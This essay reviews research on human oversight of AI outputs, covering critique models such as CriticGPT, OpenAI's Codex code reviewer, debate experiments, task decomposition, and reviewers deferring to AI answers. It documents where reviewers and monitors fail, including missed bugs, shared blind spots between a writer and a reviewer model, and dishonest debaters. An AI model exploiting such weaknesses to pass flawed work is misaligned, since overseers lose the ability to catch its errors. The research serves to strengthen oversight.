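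Reviewers listed about 50% more flaws with the critiques. They might have been accepting bad suggestions, so the researchers asked the writers of the misleading summaries to check the results. Reviewers found the hidden flaw 45% of the time with critiques and 27% without. The share of their criticisms that the writers considered valid hardly changed (71% with critiques, 73% without).

This supports the assumption that reviewers had trouble finding flaws. They had no time limit, and the instructions told them to take long enough to cover everything. Even with help, they missed more than half of the hidden flaws, and most of the additional flaws they found were minor. The instructions also told them to read only as much of the original text as they needed, so some may have missed flaws because they hadn't read the relevant passage. A critique would help in that case too, by reducing how much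 they had to read.

Critics of this kind can also detect problems that they fail to explain. Saunders and colleagues found that their models were better at detecting flaws in answers than at explaining them, and that larger models did not clearly close the gap. A reviewer who gets only written critiques therefore misses some of what the model can detect. A bare warning that something is probably wrong might convey some of it, although that is closer to a verdict than a critique.

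### Training a critic on inserted bugs

OpenAI's next critic, CriticGPT, reviewed code. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) describe it in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* as a version of GPT-4 that quotes parts of an answer and comments on what is wrong with each. In one example, a user wants a Python function that opens files only inside a folder called "safedir". ChatGPT's code checks whether the file's path starts with the folder's name. CriticGPT comments that a folder with a similar name would also pass the check.

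Training such a critic requires people to score its critiques, and someone who can't find a bug can't easily tell whether a critique has found it. The researchers got around this by having contractors insert the bugs themselves:

1. A contractor adds a subtle bug to code that ChatGPT wrote, and describes it as if they had caught it in a review.
2. The contractor checks that an existing critic misses the bug in at least one of three attempts. (The researchers did not strictly enforce this, but it made the bugs subtler.)
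3. The contractor compares three model-written critiques with their own description. They rate whether each critique catches the bug, covers the other serious problems and avoids false or trivial complaints, and how helpful it is overall.
4. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict the ratings of overall helpfulness.
5. Reinforcement learning pushes the critic towards critiques that the reward model scores highly.

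Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse. McAleese and colleagues suspect this was because contractors agreed less about which critiques were good when they had no known bug to refer to.

CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught many more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did, even though the reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. On code with natural errors, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. This preference rate is a better guide to ordinary use, because the inserted bugs resembled those CriticGPT had trained on.

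McAleese and colleagues then read the human critiques to see why people had done worse. They give three reasons, most important first: people made fewer comments, they lacked knowledge of particular programming libraries, and some bugs were very hard to spot. This is an informal diagnosis, made after the tool was built, and it only partly fits the assumption that reviewers can't find flaws. Fewer comments may mean that people stopped looking too soon, in which case a checklist might recover some of the same bugs without a critic.

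In another test, the researchers ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that one contractor had already rated "flawless", most of it unrelated to code. When CriticGPT flagged a problem, a contractor who read the critique agreed 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, a second contractor gave "flawless" answers such a low rating only 6% of the time. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from selecting which answers to review again, which helps people notice that an answer has a flaw more than it helps them find the flaw.

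### Why the team caught no more bugs than the critic

Contractors wrote much more comprehensive critiques with CriticGPT's help than alone, but these were no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own. The assisted critiques included fewer false bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's, though more than those people wrote without it.

The way they used the tool explains this fairly well. CriticGPT's comments were already in the form when a contractor opened it. Contractors often kept a comment as it was and often deleted one, but they added their own less often. Deleting comments can remove false alarms but can't find another bug. In general:

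- Share of bugs the team reports = r × k + (1 − r) × f

Here r is the share of bugs the critic finds, k is the share of its correct comments that the person keeps, and f is the share of the critic's misses that the person finds. Suppose, using invented figures, that r is 80%, k is 95% and f is 20%. The team then reports 76% + 4% = 80% of the bugs, the same share as the critic alone. If the person also deletes half of the critic's false comments, the team looks like the one in the experiment, with as many bugs found as the critic alone and fewer false alarms.

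A person can catch more bugs than the critic only by looking where the critic found nothing, and they have little reason to look there when the form already lists several problems. Here f is the correction rate from the earlier studies, applied to the bugs the critic missed instead of its wrong answers.

Whether the team outperformed the AI therefore depends on the measure. Jain and colleagues cite CriticGPT as a case where the team could not outperform the AI alone, which is true for the number of bugs found. McAleese and colleagues emphasise that no setting of the critic alone matched the team's combination of bugs found and false alarms avoided. For training data, this second comparison matters too, because a false alarm penalises good work.

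The experiment has other limits. The code samples were short, and the researchers did not study bugs spread across many lines. They also didn't test whether a model trained with critic-assisted reviews ends up writing better code. They note that a critic could remove some human biases but introduce consistent new ones, which a model in training could learn to exploit.

### Bugs found and false alarms

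A critic that makes more claims is more likely to mention the real bug and more likely to invent one. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this after training. Their system generated 28 candidate critiques for each piece of code and picked the one with the highest total:

- Total = reward model's score + length bonus × number of passages criticised

A larger bonus produced longer critiques that caught more bugs but also contained more false claims. The researchers did not know which setting would be best for people collecting training data, because finding out would have required running the whole process separately at each setting.

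OpenAI's later work took a clearer position. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (2025), Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues describe a code reviewer that comes with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. They argue that safeguards often fail because people find them too slow or noisy and stop using them. They therefore accepted that the reviewer would catch somewhat fewer bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms. By their reasoning, a comment is worth showing if this quantity is positive:

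- P(comment is correct) × cost saved − cost of checking it − P(comment is wrong) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose checking a comment takes five minutes and a false alarm wastes another ten. A comment that would save an hour is worth showing if it has at least a 21% chance of being right. The minimum rises to 75% for a comment that would save only ten minutes, and falls to 1.5% for one that would save 1,000 minutes. A critic should therefore flag a possible loss of customers in the migration script even when it is probably wrong, but should not flag doubts about a variable's name. A single threshold for all comments would handle one of these cases badly. Users of the Codex reviewer can change its threshold with written instructions, for the whole codebase or parts of it.

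The trade-off also eases when the critic has better information. CriticGPT was given one short piece of code, and Trębacz and colleagues say such earlier work was unsuitable for practical use. Their reviewer can read the whole codebase and run the code. With this access, GPT-5 caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms, and training it specifically for code review improved the results further.

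By October 2025, the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 proposed code changes a day from outside OpenAI. Inside the company, authors changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments. This suggests many comments were useful, but an author may change code to satisfy the reviewer even when there was no real bug. Trębacz and colleagues also report, without giving a figure, that fewer of the changes people accepted needed later bug fixes. They do not compare human reviewers with and without the tool, so the tool's effect on their error rate is unknown.

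The setting that makes the reviewer's comments trustworthy also makes the absence of a comment less reliable. The reviewer commented on 36% of the changes that Codex had written entirely by itself. People could easily take the lack of a comment on the rest to mean that the code is fine, and Trębacz and colleagues call this kind of over-reliance a serious risk. The same underlying model also writes and reviews the code, so the writer and reviewer may share blind spots. As a rough check, the researchers compared how often developers acted on comments about Codex's code (46%) and about code written by people (53%). They take the similar rates as a sign that the reviewer still works on its own model's code. But this comparison misses any bug that both the writer and reviewer overlook, because such a bug produces no comment.

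During training, OpenAI prefers the opposite setting. Automatic checks on a model learning to write code can be oversensitive, because no person has to read each false alarm.

### Debates between two sides

In a debate, two people or models argue for different answers and a judge decides between them. A judge who knows less than the debaters might still be able to tell which argument is sound, particularly if each side points out the other's mistakes.

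*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), an early test with people, found no benefit from debate. Each question was about a story of around 5,000 words and had one right and one wrong answer. Fourteen professional writers read the stories and argued for whichever answer the researchers assigned them, supporting it with one to three short quotations. They earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer. The 194 judges had 90 seconds with each story, too little to read it. They saw the story alone, with both sides' quotations, or with the quotations and the arguments.

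Judges did worst with the story alone and best with the quotations. Adding the arguments did not help. Judges who said in a survey afterwards that they had read the quotations were more accurate than those who had not, but reading the arguments made no significant difference. The judges' problem seems to have been finding the relevant passage in 90 seconds. Given the quotations, they could apparently work out the rest for themselves. Jain and colleagues later found much the same with new reviewers in fact-checking.

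The writers had worked independently, so neither side had answered the other. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. Judges performed about equally well with and without the arguments.

Later experiments, mainly by Michael and colleagues (2023) and Khan and colleagues (2024), had better results with judges who could not read the story at all. Both used questions from the same collection of stories. McAleese and colleagues report that judges in the Khan experiments tended to be more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. This is encouraging because the worry is that more persuasive debaters would mislead judges more. Jain and colleagues conclude from the human studies that debate helps only when the debaters know something the judge does not.

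When judges cannot see the story, it is unclear why a debate would improve their answers. The arguments also tell them what is in the story, so they might improve because of the new information and not because comparing arguments is easier than answering the question. An experiment could separate these explanations by giving some judges only the passages that the debaters quote. Parrish and colleagues made that comparison with judges who could search the story, and the quotations accounted for the whole benefit.

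More recent fact-checking experiments by Jain and colleagues fit this reading. Human reviewers did worst when they saw two AI outputs that argued for opposite ratings. The reviewers could search the web themselves, so the outputs contained little that they could not have found. The experiments did not include rebuttals, though, so they were not a full test of debate.

Experiments can vary the format more easily when the judge is a language model. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) compared debate with "consultancy", in which one model argues for an assigned answer, whether or not it is correct. In double consultancy, the judge reads a case for each answer, but the two models don't respond to each other.

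| What the judge read | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| A case for one answer | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| Separate cases for both answers | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| A debate | 82.5% | 65.7% |

Most of the improvement came from hearing both sides. Debate added a further 0.3 points on the easy questions and 3.7 on the hard ones. Extended rebuttal seems to have contributed little, since judges were about as accurate after one round of debate as after two. Human judges might react differently, but the result suggests that reviewers who now see a case for only one answer would get most of the benefit just from seeing a case for the other.

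These models date from before 2025. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) continues research on debate as a way to reward models during training. For human judges, several old problems remain open. AISI recounts that in OpenAI's human experiments around 2020, dishonest debaters could win with ambiguous language or with long arguments whose flaws were hard to find. OpenAI's researchers proposed a form of cross-examination to counter ambiguity, but Michael and colleagues did not use it. A newer design, prover-estimator debate, has theoretical support as a remedy for some arguments with hidden flaws, but AISI lists testing it with people as future work.

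### Dividing programs so that people can repair them

When a piece of work is too large to follow, a model can divide it into parts. It isn't obvious which division will help. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming*, measured this directly by timing people as they repaired faulty programs. They scored each division with a quantity they call assistive value:

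- Assistive value = ∫₀ᵀ (share of tests passed at time t) dt

This is the area under a graph of the program's quality while the person works on it, up to a time limit T. Suppose a program passes 40% of its tests at first and the limit is 60 minutes. If one division lets a person fix everything after 30 minutes, its value is 0.4 × 30 + 1 × 30 = 42. If another lets them fix everything after 10 minutes, its value is 0.4 × 10 + 1 × 50 = 54. The value is higher when repairs are quicker or more complete.

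The researchers had several models divide the same programs in different ways, then asked people to repair the results and explain how the division had helped or hindered them. They chose just five pairs from these records, each showing a helpful and an unhelpful division of the same program, and put them in GPT-4's instructions as examples. GPT-4 then criticised a first attempt at dividing a new program, revised it, and picked the version it predicted would help people most. To avoid fixing or adding a bug during the division, an automatic check tested whether the divided program gave the same outputs as the original.

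Thirty programmers tested the method on 30 competition problems that GPT-4 had failed to solve. Eleven were experts, six of them medallists in national or international programming olympiads.

| Programs that people fully repaired | Original program | Divided program |
|---|---|---|
| Non-experts | 30.0% | 63.3% |
| Experts | 56.7% | 90.0% |

With help, experts and non-experts each repaired ten more of the 30 programs, and non-experts did about as well as experts without help. Non-experts also took 12 minutes instead of 40 to get programs to pass 68% of their tests. The benefit was concentrated on hard problems, as expected if size and complexity hold people back. Simply turning every loop and condition into its own function worked less well.

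The best divisions shortened the pieces and also made omissions visible, much as an ecological display does. In one problem about piles, the model put two special cases into separate functions, and people quickly saw that a third was missing. In another problem, the names of two functions showed that the program treated each door separately, although the doors affected one another.

When people compared two divisions without repairing the programs, they picked the more useful one 49.5% of the time, no better than chance. GPT-4 picked correctly 78.1% of the time with the examples and 66.7% without them. People's poor judgment here is a warning against designing an assistant around what reviewers say they would like. Players in the kitchen experiments of Bastani and colleagues also misjudged which tip would help.

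The experiment tested repair more than oversight. Every program was faulty and participants had to debug it, so they didn't need to notice that something was wrong and had no chance to reject a sound program. Wen and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not test programs with the kind of subtle errors people tend to overlook. In the migration, dividing the script into reading, converting and writing would help someone who had already decided to look for lost records more than someone who approved the job without checking it.

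Dividing the programs also helped GPT-4, whose accuracy at judging its own programs rose from 10.2% to 42.9% on one set of problems. The difficulty was evidently not limited to people, and the same tool could improve an automated reviewer.

Current models solve most competition problems themselves, so that task is now mainly of historical interest. Later studies of subtasks had worse results, but the assistants that Xu and colleagues and Shi and colleagues tested also filled in many of the answers. Wen and colleagues chose how to divide the work by measuring the effect on people, and they left the person to check every piece. This difference, together with the 29% rise in errors among blood-bank technologists, suggests that dividing the work is safer than doing part of it for the reviewer, although no experiment here compares the two on the same AI outputs.

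### Which methods began with a diagnosis

Of these methods, only the blood-bank programs clearly grew out of studying how people fail. Saunders and colleagues chose to help people find flaws partly because they expected the effect to be easiest to measure there. They had first tried having people compare answers, which was harder to work with. Parrish and colleagues took inspiration from courtrooms and political debates. Both sets of experiments later revealed something about how reviewers fail. People overlook flaws they can recognise once someone points them out, which supports using critiques. The judges of the written debates mainly lacked the right passage, which does not support using debate.

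Trębacz and colleagues started by diagnosing why developers abandon review tools, not why they miss bugs. Their reviewer's low rate of false alarms addresses the abandonment. Whether it also helps developers miss fewer bugs depends on what they do with the code the reviewer doesn't comment on.

Wen and colleagues assumed that complexity was the obstacle, then chose which division to use based on people's repairs. Measuring results can partly replace diagnosis, because a developer who knows which help works may not need to know exactly why. This is practical when tests can score a repair within seconds. Scoring a single review of a research plan or a medical summary might take an expert hours, so a developer can try far fewer kinds of help and has more reason to find out first where reviewers go wrong.

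## Stopping reviewers from deferring to the AI

Some reviewers are able to judge an AI's work correctly but adopt its answer anyway. More evidence may not help them, because they already had enough. Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997) found in *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems* that this can happen to experts. An early suggestion from flight-planning software could shape how airline pilots and dispatchers (who plan flights from the ground) understood the situation and lead them to a poor decision.

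*Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (Layton, Smith and McCoy, 1994) describes the pilots' experiment in detail. Thirty pilots, who averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying, rerouted flights around bad weather in four cases. The researchers randomly assigned ten pilots to each of three versions of the software. In the sketching version, pilots drew routes on a map and the computer worked out the fuel and arrival time. In the on-request version, they could also ask the computer for a route that stayed within limits they set on turbulence and rain. The automatic version added a suggestion that appeared as soon as the computer found a problem with the original route.

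In one case, a line of thunderstorms blocked the way. Eighteen of the 20 pilots who could get a suggestion from the computer took its route, which passed fairly close to the storm. Only two of the ten pilots who sketched their own routes chose that one, and six stayed further away. As they worked, those six talked about what would happen if the storm did not move as forecast.

The computer's route was reasonable in that case, but another case tested the pilots with a bad one. The computer treated forecasts as certain, so it recommended flying between two severe storms that might merge. According to *An empirical evaluation of graphical interfaces to support flight planning*, a report on the same experiment, one of the designs caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor change of route. This was presumably the automatic version, the only one that showed the route to pilots who had not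 asked for it.

Layton and colleagues consider "overreliance" too shallow an explanation. Pilots who sketched had to choose each leg of the route, so they zoomed in and saw how close it came to the storm. Pilots who received a finished route mostly looked at it on the national map, where it seemed fine. All of them presumably knew that forecasts can be wrong, but sketching made them much more likely to use that knowledge. Sketchers did worse in a case where headwinds made the southern route slower. Four of the ten chose that route and used about 3% more fuel, while 19 of the other 20 pilots went north.

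### Three reasons to adopt the AI's answer

Reviewers may defer to the AI for several reasons, which call for different remedies. Anchoring means starting from an answer one has already seen and adjusting too little. Confirmation bias means looking for support for an answer and discounting evidence against it. A reviewer may also accept an answer because checking it doesn't seem worth the effort.

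| Cause | What the reviewer of the migration does | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Reads "migration complete" and judges everything else from there | Show the evidence before the agent's report |
| Confirmation bias | Opens some new records, finds them correct and takes this as proof | Ask what would show that records were lost, then look for it |
| Saving effort | Skips the comparison because it means writing two queries | Run the queries for the reviewer |

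Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, explain over-reliance as the result of people weighing costs against benefits. They argue that explanations failed to reduce it in earlier studies because reading an explanation made it no cheaper to find out whether the AI was right. On this view, a check is worth making if:

- P(AI is wrong) × P(check reveals the error) × benefit of catching it > cost of the check

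Suppose that one migration report in 100 is wrong, and that spending half an hour reading the script reveals half of the faults. Reading it is worthwhile only if catching a fault saves more than 100 hours. If comparing row counts takes a minute and reveals nine faults in ten, the comparison is worthwhile if catching a fault saves more than about two hours. Losing 40 customers probably hurts the company more than losing 100 hours of work, but the reviewer may bear little of that harm. The company can make the check quicker or give the reviewer more reason to care about the result.

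Reviewers probably don't defer only to save effort, though. In the fact-checking experiments by Jain and colleagues, wrong verdicts still misled reviewers who could double their pay by being accurate.

### Teachers checking a wrong grade

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) describes an experiment that asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review a grade of 5 out of 10 for a student's exercise. The grade was very easy to check, because a list beside the exercise marked each of its five answers as correct or incorrect and the teachers only had to count. Some teachers saw an exercise with four correct answers, for which 5 was too harsh and 8 was fair, while others saw one with a single correct answer, for which 5 was too lenient and 2 was fair. The researchers also randomized whether teachers were told that the grade came from a colleague or from an AI.

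Teachers' own grades were still about 1.4 points away from the fair grade on average when the harsh grade was labeled as a colleague's, and about 1.6 points away when it was labeled as an AI's. This raw difference is about 14%, smaller than the study's regression estimate of 22%. The label made no significant difference when the grade was too lenient.

Teachers apparently did not trust the AI more in general, since on average they rated it below a colleague on qualities such as ability and fairness. In the harsh condition, teachers who thought the grader able and responsible were more likely to leave the low grade alone, and these perceptions statistically account for over half of the label's effect. But teachers gave the ratings after choosing a grade, so some may have been justifying their choice. According to Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, the teachers least likely to challenge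 a harsh AI grade were younger, had postgraduate degrees or were confident with technology.

The experiment isolates the effect of the label, but it can't measure how much the 5 itself anchored teachers, because every group saw it. Each teacher also graded only one imaginary student. If the pattern holds elsewhere, reviewers may find it harder to overturn an AI's unfair criticism of good work than its approval of bad work. An assistant's false alarms would then do more harm than a developer might expect, given that reviewers are free to dismiss them.

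### An early success that may have relied on deference

Deference can also look like good oversight. This may have happened in Anthropic's 2022 experiment, where chatting with an unreliable model improved people's answers. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* reports this experiment and uses a design called sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. Researchers choose a task that the model can do better than the participants but worse than experts. The participants then try to get reliable answers out of the model without help from the experts, who judge the results at the end. This puts the participants in much the same position as people overseeing an AI that knows more than they do, except that the experts can tell when the participants fail.

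Anthropic simplified the design by using multiple-choice questions with known answers in place of experts. One set came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions up to professional level. The other came from QuALITY, whose questions are about stories of around 5,000 words, and participants had only five minutes per question. Each participant answered 100 questions while chatting freely with the model, and another 100 without it.

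| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, with the best prompting tested | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The figures for people come from only four participants per task. Anthropic excluded a fifth participant from each task who had beaten the model without help, because sandwiching requires participants who know less than the model. Participants also saw the correct answer after every question, which real overseers would not. However, the participants' accuracy barely improved between the first and second halves of the assisted questions.

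The participants believed they had learned to cross-examine the model. Some asked it for separate facts before asking for an answer, which one said helped them "not get primed into believing false answers". In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the conversations and suggest that on MMLU people simply answered when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages in conversations that ended in a right answer and 5.6 in those that ended in a wrong one. They did best when they sent none. The pattern also appeared in a replication with a stronger model, but not on QuALITY, where people had no time to read the story and so could rarely know the answer themselves.

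The message counts are weak evidence, because people probably talk longer about harder questions. But simple arithmetic shows that the strategy could have been enough to produce the observed score of 75.4%. MMLU questions have four options, so someone who knows 43% of the answers and guesses the rest will score about 57%, which is what these participants scored without the model. If they instead accept the model's answer whenever they don't know, and the model is right on 57% of those questions, they will score about 76%. The calculation favors this explanation by assuming that questions people find hard are no harder for the model, but it also ignores better prompting, which raised the model's accuracy.

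This strategy produces a gain without anyone detecting a mistake in the model's reasoning. The gain comes from knowledge that people have and the model lacks, so it shrinks as models improve. Once the model has all of the reviewer's knowledge, the reviewer adds nothing and would accept every remaining error.

### Research that made people surer of wrong answers

Recchia and colleagues then ran a trial in which people had more time to check. They recruited 106 freelancers in the UK and gave each of them 48 questions over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language, and each had two possible answers. For each question, participants:

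1. estimated the probability of each answer
2. read an answer by OpenAI's GPT-4, knowing that it was right "most of the time, but not all of the time"
3. revised their estimate
4. researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using AI
5. gave a final estimate

Half of the participants also received six questions that GPT-4 wrote to help them check its answer. These participants were right 73% of the time and the others 74%, a difference well within what chance could produce. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, so people would have done at least as well by accepting all of its answers without doing any research.

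When GPT-4 was wrong, participants in both groups became more confident in its answer after researching it. Many treated a lack of contradiction as support. One wrote that no information "specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that the AI must be correct. The research had some value, because participants moved further towards GPT-4's answer when it was right than when it was wrong.

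Becoming more confident in an answer after searching and finding nothing against it can be reasonable. Suppose that an AI is right 75% of the time, and that research exposes three in ten of its wrong answers. Someone who finds nothing should then be about 81% confident that the AI is right, while someone who finds a contradiction should be certain that it is wrong. Average confidence in the wrong answers should therefore fall from 75% to about 57%. In the trial it rose, which suggests that people gave too much weight to finding nothing, or to finding support for some part of the answer. However, there were only 12 wrong answers, so a few misleading questions could have had a large effect.

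Most of GPT-4's suggested questions did not direct people to the contradictions. Experts who looked at the 12 wrong answers judged that only 39% of the suggestions would lead a non-expert towards the truth, and only 55% of those GPT-4 had marked as high priority. A better prompt against confirmation bias would describe the evidence to expect if the answer were wrong. For the migration, it could mention that a failed transfer would leave some old customer numbers with no match in the new database.

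Making people consider the other answer may also help. An earlier version of the paper, by Recchia and colleagues (2025), describes a separate experiment with 192 people. Half of them read the model's arguments for both answers before chatting with it, which improved their accuracy when the model was wrong. Overall, though, they were right 73% of the time, still no better than the model's 75%.

### Making people think before they see the answer

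Cognitive forcing means interrupting a decision so that people have to think analytically. It comes from medicine, where it includes checklists and pauses before a diagnosis. With AI, the usual version makes reviewers commit to a view before they see the AI's answer, which mainly addresses anchoring.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three ways of delaying an AI's suggestion, with 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI made suggestions but misidentified the key ingredient in a quarter of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation straight away. In the three forcing groups, people had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button, depending on the group, before they saw the suggestion. The table shows how well people picked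 out the ingredient.

| | No AI | AI with immediate explanation | AI with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right across all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing restored a little under half of the corrections that people lost when they saw the AI's answer immediately, but it did not noticeably raise overall accuracy. Because the AI was wrong a quarter of the time, the figures imply that accuracy fell from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right, so people may have relied on it less whether it was right or wrong. The three versions of forcing did not differ significantly, so it is unclear whether committing to an answer works better than a short wait.

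People tended to do better on cases the AI got wrong when they used designs they trusted and liked less. On the full task, including the choice of replacement, the forcing designs significantly helped only people who enjoy demanding thought. Someone trying to save effort can type a quick guess and then accept the AI's answer anyway.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tried forcing on a task closer to reviewing an agent. They had 214 people review an AI's plans for five writing tasks, along with the drafts based on those plans. They planted an error in three of the plans. One group had to say what the AI had assumed at some step of the plan. Another had to pick the most important step and say what would happen if it changed. A third group did both, and a fourth did neither.

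People who looked for assumptions accepted faulty work least often, and those who imagined a changed step accepted it most often. Only the difference between these two groups was statistically significant. Neither group differed clearly from people who got no prompt, so the experiment is weak evidence that the prompts reduced over-reliance. Participants nevertheless found the question about a changed step more helpful.

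The statistical model that adjusts for differences between people makes the result harder to interpret. In that model, the prompt to look for assumptions lowered the odds of accurate feedback by more than half compared with no prompt, even though the group given that prompt had the highest accuracy before adjustment. The model also reverses the difference between faulty and sound plans, so the analysis may have coded accuracy the wrong way round. Participants also read and rated the plan and draft before any prompt appeared, so the prompts could encourage a second look but could not prevent anchoring.

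### Physicians who gave up sound first answers

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested the strictest form of forcing with 48 physicians, including 18 final-year medical students. Participants classified 40 heart sound recordings as normal or abnormal, with advice from an AI they believed was 96% accurate. Half saw the advice before classifying each recording. The others gave their own answer first, then saw the advice and could change their answer.

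The AI's accuracy fell from 90% on the first ten recordings to 60%, then 50%, and finally 0%. In the last block, the sound and the on-screen picture also came from different recordings, as an extra sign that something was broken. People's accuracy with the AI fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the last block, those who answered before seeing the advice scored 52%, while those who saw the advice first scored 65%. With 24 people in each group, this is better evidence that forcing people to answer first failed to help than that it did harm.

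The physicians in the forced group answered before seeing any advice, so anchoring can't explain why they went wrong. Their first answers were about as accurate at the end as at the beginning, but they grew less confident in them and often gave up correct answers. Their confidence fell faster than their trust in the AI. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 said so when asked directly about changes.

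Deferring made some sense, given what the researchers had told them. Suppose a physician working alone is right 75% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. If they disagree with an AI that is 96% accurate, there is an 89% chance that the AI is right, so each disagreement looks like the physician's error. Forcing shows people that they disagree with the AI, but it gives them no way to tell who is wrong.

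The number of disagreements is more informative than any single one. The same physician would disagree with the 96% accurate AI on about three recordings in ten, but would disagree on seven or eight if the AI were always wrong. Few people keep such a count, but software that records physicians' first answers easily could. A hospital could then investigate a sudden rise, even if its physicians had deferred to the AI each time. Schlicker and colleagues similarly suggest that hospitals and developers may be better placed than a busy physician to notice a malfunction. A rise in disagreements could also mean that the physicians were tired or the patients unusual, so someone would still need to establish the correct diagnosis in a sample of cases.

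### When a first view has little to rest on

Asking for a first view helps only if that view is often right and the reviewer keeps it. When an AI gives the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question:

- Correction rate ≈ P(first view is right) × P(reviewer keeps it)

If reviewers' first views are right on 80% of the AI's errors but they keep only half of those correct views, they correct 40% of the errors. A remedy for deference could double that. If their first views are right on only 20% of the AI's errors, they can't correct more than 20% even by ignoring the AI. In the study by Shi and colleagues, perfect forcing could have recovered the 16 points that reviewers' correction rate lost when they saw three candidate answers. But unaided reviewers still missed 63% of the AI's errors, and catching those required some other kind of help.

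In the trial by Recchia and colleagues, every participant gave an estimate before seeing GPT-4's answer, as cognitive forcing recommends. But these estimates gave the right answer the equivalent of only about a 54% chance, where 50% is a pure guess. Someone who knows no surgery has no basis for keeping their estimate when GPT-4 disagrees. One participant facing a legal question felt they had "no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". Deferring was reasonable for that person, whose main problem was a lack of knowledge.

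*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) cites a similar result from a 2014 trial, in which cognitive forcing did not reduce diagnostic errors among medical students. By contrast, nearly half of the people in the meal experiment could pick the right ingredient from about ten options on the meals the AI got wrong, because they could see the food for themselves. Forcing therefore had correct judgments to protect. The physicians' first answers were also sound, which makes their result more worrying for oversight.

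To tell whether reviewers are deferring to the AI or can't spot its errors on their own, developers can collect unaided judgements on cases where the AI is wrong. If reviewers do badly alone, they need evidence or training, or the developers need more capable reviewers. If they do well alone but badly after seeing the AI's answer, developers can vary when the answer appears, how they prompt reviewers to look for contradictions, and how much effort checking takes, and see which change gets reviewers correcting the AI's errors again.

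Forcing also takes time. A 30-second wait on each of 10,000 outputs adds about 83 hours, so forcing is easier to justify for irreversible actions than for routine ones. Reviewers can also rarely form a view without knowing what the AI concluded, because they are reviewing its output. Recchia and colleagues point out that even guessing what a capable model would say may bias people.

A developer can still control the order in which information appears around the output. For the migration, the developer could show the reviewer the two row counts and ask for their view before showing the agent's claim of success.

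## When the AI judges better than the reviewer

Showing a reviewer the evidence before the agent's claim protects the reviewer's own judgement, which is worth doing only if that judgement is good. If an AI judges the work better than the reviewer, a company could let the AI decide and stop designing tools around the person.

### The case for letting the AI decide

A person who can overrule an AI improves the results only if:

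- P(AI is wrong) × P(person corrects it) > P(AI is right) × P(person overturns it)

Suppose the AI is right 95% of the time and the reviewer corrects 40% of its errors. The reviewer then does more good than harm only if they overturn fewer than about one in 48 of its right answers. If the AI is right 99% of the time, the limit is about one in 250. A reviewer whose skill stays the same can therefore start to make the results worse as the AI improves.

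An AI judge is also fast. According to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), a system at the AAAI-26 conference reviewed all of the nearly 23,000 papers in the main programme in less than 24 hours. And in Anthropic's test of dangerous commands, the human testers caught very little that the classifier missed.

### Expert reviews of research papers

Those testers were distracted and had little at stake. Peer review, in which researchers comment on a paper before a journal publishes it, allows a comparison with experts who are trying hard.

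*AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compares AI and human reviews of 124 papers from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to review drafts. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the human review they had received as high or very high quality. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same papers, once with the instructions given to the human reviewers and once with a tailored prompt and web search. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then judged the AI reviews against the human ones in both orders, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 preferred it both times.

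*AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* (Turner, 2026) reports a comparison of paired AI and human reviews. Three former journal editors, who didn't know that an AI had written one review in each pair, preferred the AI's in 26 of 30 judgements. GPT-5.5 preferred the AI review every time. The AI reviews made incorrect claims at about a third of the rate of the human reviews and cited no invented sources.

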